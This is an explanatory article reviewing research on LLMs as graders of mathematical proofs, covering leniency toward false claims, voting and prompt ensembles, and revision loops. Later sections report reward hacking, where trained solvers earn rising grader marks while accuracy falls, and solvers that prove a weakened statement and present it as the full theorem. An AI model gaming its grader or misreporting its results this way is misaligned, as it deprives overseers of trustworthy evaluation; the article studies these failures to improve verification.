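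Giving GPT-5.2 Pro the course's marking scheme did not bring its marks closer to the experts'. The correlation between them fell from 0.69 to 0.67, and the model's average error rose from 0.13 to 0.14. This suggests that vague instructions are not why graders pass wrong proofs. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that a model's own standards for a good proof largely override its instructions.

The test can't support a conclusion that strong, because the experts used only the expert scheme. Suppose a solver quotes an advanced theorem without proving it, and the expert gives the proof full marks because the expert scheme allows this. A grader that follows the course scheme must deduct marks, so its agreement with the expert could fall even if it followed its instructions perfectly.

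With the course scheme, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 34.4% of wrong proofs, down from 38.0%, but it also failed 11.0% of correct proofs, up from about 9%. The stricter instructions seem to have made it slightly harsher on all proofs without making it much better at telling correct ones from wrong ones.

### Accepting a false claim in the question

One of QEDBench's algebra problems asked for a proof of a statement that is false. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 "proved" it by claiming that $K[x,y]$, the ring of polynomials in two variables over a field $K$, is a principal ideal domain. In such a ring, every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. (An ideal is a set that stays closed when its members are added together or multiplied by anything in the ring.)

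The ideal of polynomials with no constant term is a standard counterexample to this claim. It contains both $x$ and $y$, so if a single polynomial generated it, that polynomial would divide both and would have to be a non-zero constant. But the multiples of a non-zero constant include every polynomial, even those with a constant term, so no single polynomial can generate this ideal.

The solver added that $K[x,y]$ is "in fact, a unique factorization domain", as though this were a stronger property. The expert noted that it is the weaker one and gave the proof 0. Nearly every grader gave 0.9 to solutions that relied on made-up algebra like this, and GPT-5.2 Pro's explanation was that the argument "correctly proves both directions".

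Gonzalez and colleagues think that graders accept the premise of the question too readily. This is plausible, but the marking scheme could have had the same effect. The prompt told graders to mark only by the scheme, and a scheme that lists the steps of a proof makes no sense for a statement that has no proof. A fairer test would be to tell half the graders that the statement might be false and leave the instructions otherwise unchanged.

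Another problem asked solvers to prove a false statement, that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects every point) exactly when two properties hold. DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.75 to a solution that pointed out the statement was false, taking off marks because the solver hadn't proved it. Gonzalez and colleagues present this as a grader penalising a solver for being right. But DeepSeek-V3 also endorsed the solver's claim that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. An expert who marked GPT-5 Pro's attempt called that same claim wrong and gave the attempt 0.25. The grader may have been too generous to this solution, as well as wrong about why it should lose marks.

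Models also accept false statements when they are solving problems. *BrokenMath* (2025) measures how models respond when asked to prove theorems that researchers have altered to make them false. Ideally, the model identifies the statement as false, disproves it and recovers the original theorem. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the best model tested "proved" the false statement about 29% of the time. A model that accepts a false statement as a solver may well accept it as a grader, though *BrokenMath* didn't measure this. Its grader received both the original and the altered theorem, so it didn't have to discover the falsehood.

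### Confident and well-typeset writing

A proof full of formulas can look rigorous even if its logic is broken. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for maths, and compared this with the graders' marks. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is indistinguishable from zero.

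These correlations are weak. Even for Qwen 2.5 Max, the density of the typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in marks. The correlations also don't establish that dense typesetting raised the marks, because better proofs might contain more formulas. That explanation is less likely because the correlation was near zero for GPT-5.2 Pro, whose marks agreed best with the experts'. A direct test would give graders the same proof in plain words and in dense notation.

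Two experiments come closer to showing a cause because they changed the text itself. Gonzalez and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who added openers such as "Thought process:" to responses and got graders to accept ones they should have rejected. When Brown and colleagues varied the wording of their reviewer's note, "definitely" influenced Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than "might" did, and a claim from a domain expert influenced it more than a claim from an earlier model. Both results suggest that superficial features of a text can change a verdict, although Brown and colleagues varied the reviewer's confidence, not the solver's.

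In QEDBench, solvers that timed out sometimes output only the problem followed by an error message. The experts gave these outputs 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, and one of its explanations attributed the credit to the problem's context and formatting. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about an unrelated graph problem because the proof was logically coherent. None of these marks is a pass, so they raise the grader's average mark without adding to its false passes.

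### Checking too many things at once

A grader has to check a proof's algebra, theorems and citations, and whether the proof answers the question. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, describe a system that writes and checks proofs of open research problems. In their experience, a single grader doing all these checks repeatedly missed critical issues, so they split the work into two stages. One checks the proof's structure, including whether it addresses the original problem and whether its sources exist and contain the theorems it cites. The other checks the mathematics step by step.

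An and colleagues say that the single grader spread its attention too thinly, but they give no figures for how much it missed. Naik and colleagues offer better evidence, since a single prompt combining all their separate checks did no better than an ordinary prompt. This doesn't prove that attention is the problem, because a grader that runs each check separately also gets more chances to find the error.

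*Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs* proposes a related cause, which it calls "context poisoning". When a grader reads a whole proof at once, plausible statements elsewhere in it can hide a subtle flaw. This would help explain why errors planted in otherwise correct proofs are hard for graders to find.

A graph theory problem in QEDBench shows how a grader can overlook a missing condition in a solution it otherwise accepts. Solvers had to define the dual of a graph drawn in the plane. The dual has one vertex for each region of the drawing and one edge for each original edge. It has as many regions as the original graph has vertices, but only if the original is connected. For example, two separate triangles have 6 vertices, 6 edges and 3 regions, counting the outside. Their dual has 3 vertices and 6 edges, so by Euler's formula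 it has $2-3+6=5$ regions instead of 6.

None of the five solvers' proofs used the assumption that the graph is connected, and the experts gave each proof 0.5. A Claude model gave one of them 0.9. Its explanation praised the proof's structure and construction but didn't mention connectedness. The grader may have overlooked the condition among many others, or it may never have identified the condition as necessary.

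### Whether models favour their own work

Gonzalez and colleagues also tested whether graders give higher marks to solvers from their own family, such as one GPT model marking another. After adjusting for the experts' mark, how generous each grader was overall and differences between proofs, they found only tiny effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude, DeepSeek and GPT graders marked their own families 0.002 to 0.014 lower, while Gemini marked its own 0.033 higher.

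However, Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only model that marked its own proofs and the only one with a positive effect. The other families used different models as solver and grader. An average over all proofs can hide a larger bias on the wrong ones, because correct proofs get high marks anyway. The experts failed 13.6% of Gemini's proofs. If the whole effect came from these, Gemini would have overmarked each by about 0.24. The study doesn't show that this happened, but its average can't rule it out.

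In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, including school maths, the AIME, Sudoku and factual questions, and looked at wrong answers separately. The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it passed wrong answers from itself or a related model. When the wrong answers came from other model families, better solvers passed slightly fewer of them.

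Lu and colleagues measure how useful a grader is by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the share of the grader's passes that are correct. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 80% of the answers the grader passes are right, the gain is 20 percentage points. This gain was largest when the solver and grader came from different model families and smallest when a model graded its own answers. It also shrank as the two models' solutions became more alike.

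Lu and colleagues conclude that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. The same result could arise without any favouritism if a model has trouble with the same problems when solving and when grading. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right. When it grades its 10 wrong answers, it may well fail on those problems again. If a weaker model from another family gets 40 problems wrong, the first model can probably solve most of those and spot the mistakes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking only the problems that both models failed to solve and comparing how the first model grades its own wrong answers with how it grades the other model's.

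Strong solvers also leave fewer mistakes for a grader to find. Lu and colleagues searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% by DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. When a Qwen3 solution still contains a mistake, the model has usually checked its work once and missed it.

Other evidence is also mixed on whether models are worse at grading their own proofs. In the Open Proof Corpus, three of the four models tested were least accurate when grading their own proofs. An and colleagues at first used the same model to write and check proofs, in separate conversations, and report that it often missed subtle flaws. But in a later test of their full system, GPT-5.5 wrote and checked 214 candidate proofs and passed 17, all of which experts accepted. With so few passes, the true share of wrong proofs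 among those it passes could still be as high as about 16%.

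## Whether better instructions and repeated grading catch the missed errors

GPT-OSS-120B passed two flawed proofs under an ordinary prompt but caught the errors under other prompts. If most missed errors are like these, developers can catch many of them with better instructions or more calls to the same model. But if a grader misses an error under every prompt, developers need a stronger model or a different kind of check. Naik and colleagues tested directly which is the case in April 2026.

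### Six models and three ordinary prompts

Six models graded AI-written olympiad proofs from IMO-GradingBench, ProofBench and ProofArena. Two were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each tested at low and high reasoning effort. The other four were open models: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. Each model used three prompts. One asks only for a careful analysis and a verdict, one uses a seven-point rubric, and the strictest, called GIMO, requires a check of every step.

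Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort. The GIMO prompt brought false passes close to zero for most models, but it made them reject many correct proofs. Balanced accuracy fell most for GPT-5.2 at high effort, by 27.3 points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a grader working step by step may reject a line that another part of the proof justifies.

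A grader that rejects everything also has no false passes, so the GIMO result doesn't show that the models found the errors. The researchers had to compare each grader's objection with the actual mistake to see whether the models had found it.

### Twelve prompts that find 137 of 140 errors

Naik and colleagues used 140 wrong and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 Mini described the error in each wrong proof using the reference solution and marking scheme, and the researchers inspected 15 of these descriptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then wrote and revised a set of prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, aiming for each error to be exposed by at least one prompt. An objection from GPT-OSS-120B counted only if a separate call to the same model judged that it matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

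The search produced 12 prompts that together caught all but 3 of the 140 errors. With the strictest, "Extreme Skeptic", the grader has to assume that the proof is wrong and reject it on any doubt, but it caught only 108 of the errors. The other prompts caught errors that this one missed because they direct the grader to look for different things. For example, one has it try small counterexamples to every stated lemma, and another has it check whether each "therefore" follows. Two of the prompts led to different verdicts on 51% of the problems.

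This is good evidence that GPT-OSS-120B can recognise most of these errors without a reference solution. But 137 out of 140 overstates how well it would do on new proofs, because Claude Code tuned the prompts on the same 140. It had instructions to keep them general, yet some seem to describe particular mistakes. One warns against concluding that a prime which divides $a+b$ must divide $b$ when $a$ and $b$ have no common factor. (3 divides $1+2$ but not 2.)

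The count also leaves out false alarms. Under one of the prompts, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 37.3% of correct proofs, so a rule that failed every proof the model objected to under any prompt would fail at least that many correct ones. GPT-OSS-20B, too, reported errors in 137 of the wrong proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B did so in only 90. For both models, about 85% of the reported errors matched the descriptions. Qwen3.5-35B may have been unable to find the errors in the other proofs, or it may have needed different prompts.

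### Using repair as a test

The "Proof Repair" prompt requires the grader to work out, for each step, what would have to change if that step were wrong. The grader must reject the proof if it can identify a specific change that the proof needs.

For example, the proof about squares covers only even numbers. The grader can still fill in the odd case itself, but having to do so is now a reason to reject the proof.

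The prompt sets no minimum size for a change, so a grader could reject a sound proof for leaving out a routine line. It also does little when the grader repeats the solver's mistake, because the grader then accepts the false step and finds nothing to repair. The prompt to give the premises of each claim is better suited to those errors.

### The twelve-call vote

The error-finding prompts were too harsh to use alone, so Naik and colleagues ran a second search for high balanced accuracy. Claude Code tried different prompts and voting rules for 30 rounds, and the researchers chose the combination that did best on 400 further proofs.

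The resulting system makes 12 calls and passes a proof if at least 8 of them pass it. Five calls use the same general prompt. The other seven use different prompts, which tell the grader to check, for example, whether the solver proved exactly what the problem asked or whether every theorem's conditions hold. These prompts are milder than the first set and don't include Proof Repair. The new sceptical prompt tells the grader to accept small gaps that are trivial to fill.

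On ProofBench, the vote raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy to 85.2%, from 75.5% with its best ordinary prompt. This made it more accurate on this benchmark than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were with a single call. Naik and colleagues applied the vote only to the open models, so the frontier models might improve with it too. The vote also raised the share of proofs on which Qwen3.5-35B gave the same verdict three times, from 76.8% to 92.0%.

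The vote didn't close the gap on IMO-GradingBench, where GPT-OSS-120B with the vote still passed about 14% of wrong proofs, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.2 at high effort. GPT-OSS-120B also failed about 14% of correct proofs, the lowest rate among the graders compared. These results may overstate how well the vote works, because a fifth of IMO-GradingBench was used in the search.

### What a voting threshold can change

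Suppose a single call passes 30% of wrong proofs and fails 10% of correct ones. A developer makes five calls and chooses how many must pass the proof. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least $m$ of them pass a wrong proof is

$$\sum_{k=m}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{5-k}$$

For a correct proof, the calculation uses 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.3 and 0.7. The third column of the table changes one assumption, so that a fifth of the wrong proofs pass on every call and each call passes 12.5% of the others. A single call still passes 30% of wrong proofs, because $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 0.3$.

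| Passes needed | False passes, independent calls | False passes, shared errors | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 16.3% | 21.3% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 20.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 41.0% |

If the calls make independent errors, requiring four passes lowers both error rates compared with a single call. If they share errors, raising the threshold from three passes to five fails many more correct proofs but barely reduces false passes, because a threshold can remove only the errors that some of the calls catch. Grayzel's voting rules for three cheap models showed the same kind of trade-off.

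Running the same prompt repeatedly tends to produce the same errors. Naik and colleagues ran the best single prompt 12 times and chose the most favourable threshold afterwards, but the results were still less accurate and less consistent than the vote across different prompts.

Ospanov and colleagues found something similar when they took the most common of 16 marks for each olympiad proof. Gemini 3 Pro's QWK stayed at 0.45, and its marks were still about 1.4 points too high. Qwen3.5-27B did slightly worse than before. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, which limits what repetition can do, but repetition would not have removed a steady tendency to overmark even if the answers had varied more.

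Repeated grading helps more when a grader's marks are erratic. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares models' marks with human marks on 90 proofs. A single mark by NVIDIA's Nemotron correlated at 0.563 with the human mark, and the mean of five marks correlated at 0.726. Adding Gemini's marks raised the correlation above 0.8. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no measurable gain from repeated grading on 24 open-ended exam questions, not all of them in maths, when graders had the full scoring standard.

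A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $n$ correlated votes are worth, if the average correlation between them is $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, ten votes count as about 3.6 independent votes, and no number of votes counts as more than 5. Real panels seem to be about this correlated or worse, so a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine models count as about 2.2 independent votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates 3.51 for ten. The second study also found that varying the model family or the style of prompt doesn't eliminate shared errors. Neither study was specifically about maths, and varying the style of prompt changes less than telling a grader to test lemmas instead of checking theorems' conditions.

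### Looking harder instead of voting more

Extra calls can also be used to check the proof more closely. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting changed almost nothing on IMO-GradingBench, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found an error gave steady gains. Their best method checks the whole proof first. If no error is found, the grader concentrates on each half, then on each quarter. With three rounds, this takes at most seven checks.

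On the full IMO-GradingBench, the method raised GPT-5-mini's balanced accuracy from about 79% to 83%. The published scores imply that false passes fell from about 34% to 18%, while false fails rose from 8% to 15%. Some of the extra rejections were right, because human markers had missed critical errors in some of the proofs they marked as correct.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* describes OSVerify, a program designed to search more widely for errors without rejecting more correct proofs. The first stage divides the proof into smaller and smaller pieces and lists possible errors in each. The second stage takes one possible error at a time and judges whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if the second stage confirms a serious error often enough over repeated calls.

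The table shows how many wrong proofs GPT-OSS-120B rejected when the researchers limited false fails to 5%. Putnam100 is a set of solutions to Putnam problems.

| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary verdict | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained second stage | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

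A zero means that no useful setting met the limit. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for testing. Each set has only 35 to 50 correct proofs, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, so the 5% limit allowed one or two false fails. The percentages could therefore change noticeably on new proofs. But the improvement over voting is large on all three sets, and GPT-5-mini also did better with OSVerify than with voting on each set.

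GPT-OSS-120B is much better at judging a specific objection than at judging a whole proof, so much of its difficulty is in finding the objection. But even the trained version missed more than a third of the wrong proofs among the First Proof solutions, so better searching for errors doesn't make up for all the mathematics that a small model doesn't know.

### Free reasoning, structured reasoning and debate

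A grader's instructions can also control how it reasons. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a paper on the 2026 ICLR conference website, compares grading methods on IMO-GradingBench and a set of marked Putnam solutions. Letting models reason freely before marking often made their marks less consistent and had no significant effect on agreement with humans. Having them reason in a prescribed structure restored consistency and often improved agreement, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

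Three elaborate procedures did worse than simpler methods: debate, in which models argue about the mark before settling it; Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own judgement; and G-Eval, in which a model first writes its own evaluation steps. The most dependable method was a single prompt telling the grader to compare the solution with a reference answer. It ranked among the top three for all five models and came first for three of them.

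This doesn't contradict Naik and colleagues. Their prompts have the grader check a proof for different faults in separate calls, while a debate may only elaborate on the same misunderstanding. Their graders also had no reference solution, so they couldn't use the comparison method.

*Mixture of Graders*, a follow-up covering 13 methods, found that no single method was best for every problem. The method that turned out best for a problem differed from the best overall method in 76% of cases. This is weak evidence that different problems need different methods, because the figure would be about 92% if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck. Better evidence comes from a small model that the researchers trained to choose a method from the problem and reference alone, which reduced the average squared error in the marks by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed method.

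### Graders that run calculations

A grader could use a program to do its arithmetic and algebra. For example, code would quickly find numbers that violate a false inequality. Few published tests measure how much this improves grading.

*VeryTrace* (2026) describes a grader that translates each step of a solution into a structured form and checks it. On the GSM8K part of PROCESSBENCH, it had a false pass rate of 9.7% and a false fail rate of 11.4%. These rates give a score of about 89 by Zheng and colleagues' formula, but the grader didn't have to locate the error. OpenAI's o1-mini scored higher in 2024 without such checks, even though it had to locate the error. The *VeryTrace* test was small and covered only school word problems, but its results don't suggest that translating and checking each step works better than having a good model read the solution.

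In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models write short Python checks and improve them using examples of right and wrong answers. With GPT-5.4 writing the checks, their F1 score for predicting whether GPT-4.1's AIME answers were correct rose from 38.8 to 80.1. Because GPT-4.1 got only 36.7% of the problems right, checks that rejected every answer would also score 38.8 if F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers. The 80.1 comes from the best of several tuned runs on the same examples that guided the search. On answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the checks scored 74.8. This is encouraging for final answers, but the labels didn't cover the working, so the checks could have passed solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps.

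Calculation tools would also miss many of the errors that matter in proofs. A program can confirm every equation in a proof even if the proof leaves out a case. Few of the errors that Ospanov and colleagues planted in olympiad solutions were calculation mistakes.

### Why a stricter marking scheme changed so little

In the QEDBench test by Gonzalez and colleagues, a stricter marking scheme hardly changed how well GPT-5.2 Pro's marks agreed with the experts'. When the team tried strict pass-or-fail prompts, the graders were lenient in much the same way. This seems to conflict with the gains Naik and colleagues got from changing prompts.

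Both results can be true because the instructions cover different things. The stricter scheme specified what GPT-5.2 Pro should deduct marks for, such as using an advanced theorem without proving it, while the prompts Claude Code found describe how to look for errors. Even a large penalty for a missing case has no effect if the grader doesn't notice that the case is missing.

Instructions affect how frontier models grade. The GIMO prompt made GPT-5.2 reject far more proofs, and *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that small faults in the wording of marking schemes often misled the MathArena team's graders. It seems easy to change how harshly a model grades or what it gives credit for, but harder to change which errors it detects.

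GPT-5.2 Pro may also be unable to find some errors in university-level proofs under any prompt. Researchers could test this by running the 12 error-finding prompts on the proofs it wrongly passed and comparing its objections with the errors that Gonzalez and colleagues' experts marked. If the objections matched under at least one prompt, better instructions could help it catch those errors. Researchers would also need to run the prompts on correct proofs to see how many it wrongly failed.

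## What happens when solutions are revised to satisfy the grader

Most of the error rates so far come from solutions that nobody had adapted to suit the grader. In practice, developers often put the grader in a loop, where a solver writes a solution, the grader lists its faults, and the solver revises it until the grader finds none. Training works similarly, but across many problems and with the grader's mark as the reward.

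Both processes search for solutions that the grader accepts. The search usually has to fix real errors, but it can also end with a solution that contains an error the grader can't detect.

### The Huang and Yang pipeline

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describe a loop in which one model plays every part:

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews and improves it. The second call gives it a fresh allowance of reasoning, since a single call is usually too short for an olympiad problem.
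2. Acting as grader, the model checks each step and reports critical errors, such as false deductions, separately from gaps in the justification.
3. An optional further call removes faults from the report that aren't real.
4. The solver revises the solution and the grader checks it again.
5. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes five checks and gives up on one that keeps failing.

The grader's prompt forbids it to correct errors or fill gaps, which guards against unreported repairs.

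The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The same models scored between 21% and 38% when MathArena had each pick the best of 32 attempts. Huang and Yang report that the grader seldom misses a critical error and that a few more checks would very likely catch one it had missed, but they base this on experience and didn't measure the grader's accuracy.

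### Why an accurate grader can fail

Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, even after repeated checks. If half of a solver's solutions are correct, 95% of those that pass are correct. But if only 1 attempt in 100 at a hard problem is correct, and the solver keeps trying until the same grader passes one, that solution has an 84% chance of being wrong. In 1,000 attempts, about 10 are correct and nearly all of those pass, but so do about 50 of the 990 wrong ones.

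Revision can also make the grader's verdicts less accurate, because the solver fixes the errors that the grader reports and leaves the ones it misses. Suppose the grader correctly rejects 90 flawed solutions. Each revision has a 10% chance of making a solution correct and a 5% chance of leaving only errors that the grader misses. Otherwise, the grader rejects the solution and the solver revises it again. By the time all 90 have passed, the grader has accepted about 60 correct solutions and 30 wrong ones.

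### Twenty-eight accepted solutions

Luong and colleagues ran the Huang and Yang pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 30 advanced problems of IMO-ProofBench. They allowed up to 100 runs per problem and stopped once a run produced an accepted solution, which happened for 28 problems. Dang and colleagues pointed out in February 2026 that the pipeline's own grader had given full marks five times over to solutions that were mostly wrong.

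Human experts gave the pipeline's solutions about 52 of 210 points (24.8%). With that total, at most eight solutions could have earned 6 or more points, so at least 20 of the 28 accepted solutions had more than minor errors. The pipeline still did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, which scored 17.6%.

Dang and colleagues also ran the pipeline once per problem. It accepted 15 solutions, and ProofAutoGrader gave 14 of them the full 7 points and one 0. This suggests that a single run produces far fewer false passes, but ProofAutoGrader's marks are probably too generous, because they total 98 points, nearly twice what the experts awarded after up to 100 runs.

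The solution that got 0 proved only part of what the problem asked. When Dang and colleagues had the pipeline's grader check it 20 more times, the solution passed 6 times. At that rate, its chance of passing five independent checks is $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. But if each of 100 runs produced a solution like this and checked it five times, the chance that at least one would pass all five checks is about 22%.

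### Testing a doubtful claim on its own

Dang and colleagues use the term "Cognitive Well" for cases where revision settles on a wrong solution that both solver and grader judge to be basically correct. They think this happens because the solver has revised the proof to address the faults the grader found, and the two are usually the same model. They distinguish this from a "Cognitive Plateau", where the grader keeps finding faults that the solver can't fix.

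Their own pipeline starts with four solutions and accepts one that gets full marks in three separate gradings. If none does, the model picks out up to three claims that the most promising attempts depend on. For each claim, one fresh solver tries to prove it and another tries to prove its negation, both without access to the proof the claim came from.

Solution B of the pentagon problem shows why this could help. Its false rule about diagonals is easy to overlook when the problem is about a pentagon, but a solver that has to disprove the rule in isolation only needs to try a square.

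If exactly one of the two proofs passes, the pipeline keeps the result for the next round of solutions. If both pass, the grader must have made a mistake, because a claim and its negation can't both be true, so the pipeline treats the claim as unsettled. In each new round, one solver starts without the stored results so that the attempts don't all follow the same idea.

One geometry problem was to show that three circles all pass through the same two points. The pipeline extracted the claim that three particular lines meet at a point, and a fresh solver proved it. The solution then only had to show that the circles share one point instead of two.

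With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full pipeline scored 55% on the 30 advanced problems. A version that only wrote, graded and revised solutions scored 34.3%, although it was allowed up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline used on its hardest one. Scores typically vary by about 5 points between runs, judging by the confidence interval from ten runs with Gemini 3 Flash, so chance is unlikely to explain the 21-point gap.

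It is less clear why the method works. Dang and colleagues believe that a flawed proof makes it harder to judge the claims inside it. They tested this on 73 claims from a run with Gemini 3 Flash. The pipeline settled 30 of them (41.1%) when it saw only the claim, and 25 (34.2%) when it also saw the original problem and two attempts at it. Dang and colleagues emphasise that 20 claims were settled only in isolation, but the totals imply that another 15 were settled only with the extra material, so much of the difference could be luck. The method's gain may come mainly from working on smaller problems, or from having a solver look for a disproof.

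The pipeline's best score was 87.6%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $9 per problem. The score came from ProofAutoGrader, which tends to mark too high, although its marks were close to experts' on two runs with older Gemini models.

### Why a stricter grader worked better

Dang and colleagues tested their grader on IMO-GradingBench, counting a score of 6 or more as a pass. They also tested a version given three of the pipeline's own attempts at the problem. All three graders in the table use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only ProofAutoGrader had a reference solution.

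| Grader | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs failed | Same category as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grader | 17.2% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Strict grader with three attempts | 26.9% | 8.8% | 49.8% |
| ProofAutoGrader | 31.7% | 6.2% | 59.4% |

The strict grader matches human marks least often and has the lowest balanced accuracy, at 78%, compared with 82% for the version given three attempts and 81% for ProofAutoGrader. Yet Dang and colleagues report that their pipeline did better with the strict grader than with the three-attempt version. They expect ProofAutoGrader's false passes to cause the same problem, but give no scores for a pipeline that uses it.

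In a revision loop, a false pass does much more harm than a false fail because it can end the search with a wrong solution. After a false fail, the solver tries again and often improves the solution. If nothing ever passes, the pipeline still submits its best attempt, which may be the solution that was wrongly rejected.

Suppose 5% of a solver's attempts are correct, and the pipeline accepts an attempt if it passes three independent checks. With the strict grader, about 81% of accepted solutions would be correct, compared with 58% for ProofAutoGrader, but the solver would need nearly three times as many attempts to get one accepted. Real checks share some errors, so the benefit would be smaller.

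Dang and colleagues also mostly ignore the size of the marks while the pipeline is running. A promising new idea can reveal difficulties that the previous attempt never reached, so a grader may give the better solution a lower mark. Instead of a mark, the solver gets a short list of mistakes, some phrased as questions.

### Proofs of a different problem

A solver can also satisfy a grader by proving something easier than the original problem. While developing their QED system, An and colleagues saw some solvers add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove a special case, then present the result as the full theorem. The proof of the easier statement can be correct, as the argument for the 2024 Putnam problem would be if it claimed only $n \ge 3$.

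QED compares the statement a proof establishes with the original problem statement, word by word, and rejects the proof if they differ in any way. An and colleagues don't give a figure for how often solvers changed the problem.

For harder problems, QED uses one agent to write a plan and another to write the proof. If the proof fails, a third agent decides whether to rewrite it, change the plan or start again. On two probability problems, QED's simpler loop kept switching strategies and never finished. With separate planning, QED produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages that experts accepted.

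A revision loop doesn't always produce false passes, since experts accepted every proof that QED's GPT-5.5 grader passed. That grader was much newer than the one in Luong and colleagues' test.

### When the mark is the reward

In training, a solver can learn to get high marks for wrong solutions, which researchers call reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured how this develops. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the AIME. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of passes. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right without seeing the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

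Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The grader became worse at identifying which answers were correct, and its written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop.

Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as a critic too. The critic argues that a solution is wrong and gets a higher reward when the grader rejects it. This raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training with the answer key. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is the more useful result. But training took longer, and the critic needed a word limit because without one it soon persuaded the grader to reject almost every solution.

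A weak grader can fail even when it is given the correct answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used Qwen2.5-1.5B to mark solutions to GSM8K problems and gave it the correct answers. During training, the grader's marks rose sharply, but the solver's test accuracy peaked early. Two methods that restrict how training changes the solver largely prevented this.

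A few known answers may also be enough to keep accuracy from collapsing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that learned from its own judgements of its solutions. Late in training, its accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Supplying the correct answer for 1% of the problems prevented this.

A grader's overall error rate doesn't reliably predict how training will go. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues planted consistent errors in an automatic check. Depending on the errors, the solver learned more slowly, stopped improving early or got much worse, and the error rate didn't predict which. A consistent error rewards the same fault every time, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over many solutions.

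Researchers disagree about whether graders do more damage by passing wrong solutions or by failing correct ones. Gupta and Joshi think false passes do more. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that found the opposite when it added random grading errors to training on GSM8K. They may disagree because a solver can learn a pattern from consistent false passes but not from random ones.

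Arunkumar and colleagues trained small models to explain decisions made by access-control rules. They chose this task instead of maths because a program can work out the true reasons exactly. In one case, a generous grader gave the final model 0.94, although the model's true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. For the same amount of misranking, generous graders did 2.3 times as much damage as harsh ones. A second set of runs gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5. These results support using stricter graders in training, though the size of the benefit in maths is unknown.

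Training on a grader's marks can also work well. *QED-Nano*, which is unrelated to QED, first trained a small model to imitate proofs by a much larger one, then trained it on marks from GPT-OSS-20B, which had a marking scheme for each problem. During this second stage, the model's ProofBench score rose from 33.3% to 44.9%, with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader. Its score on a set of final-answer problems also rose, from 57.5% to 67.5%, even though it hadn't trained on such problems. This suggests that it had learned more than how to get higher marks from its proof grader.

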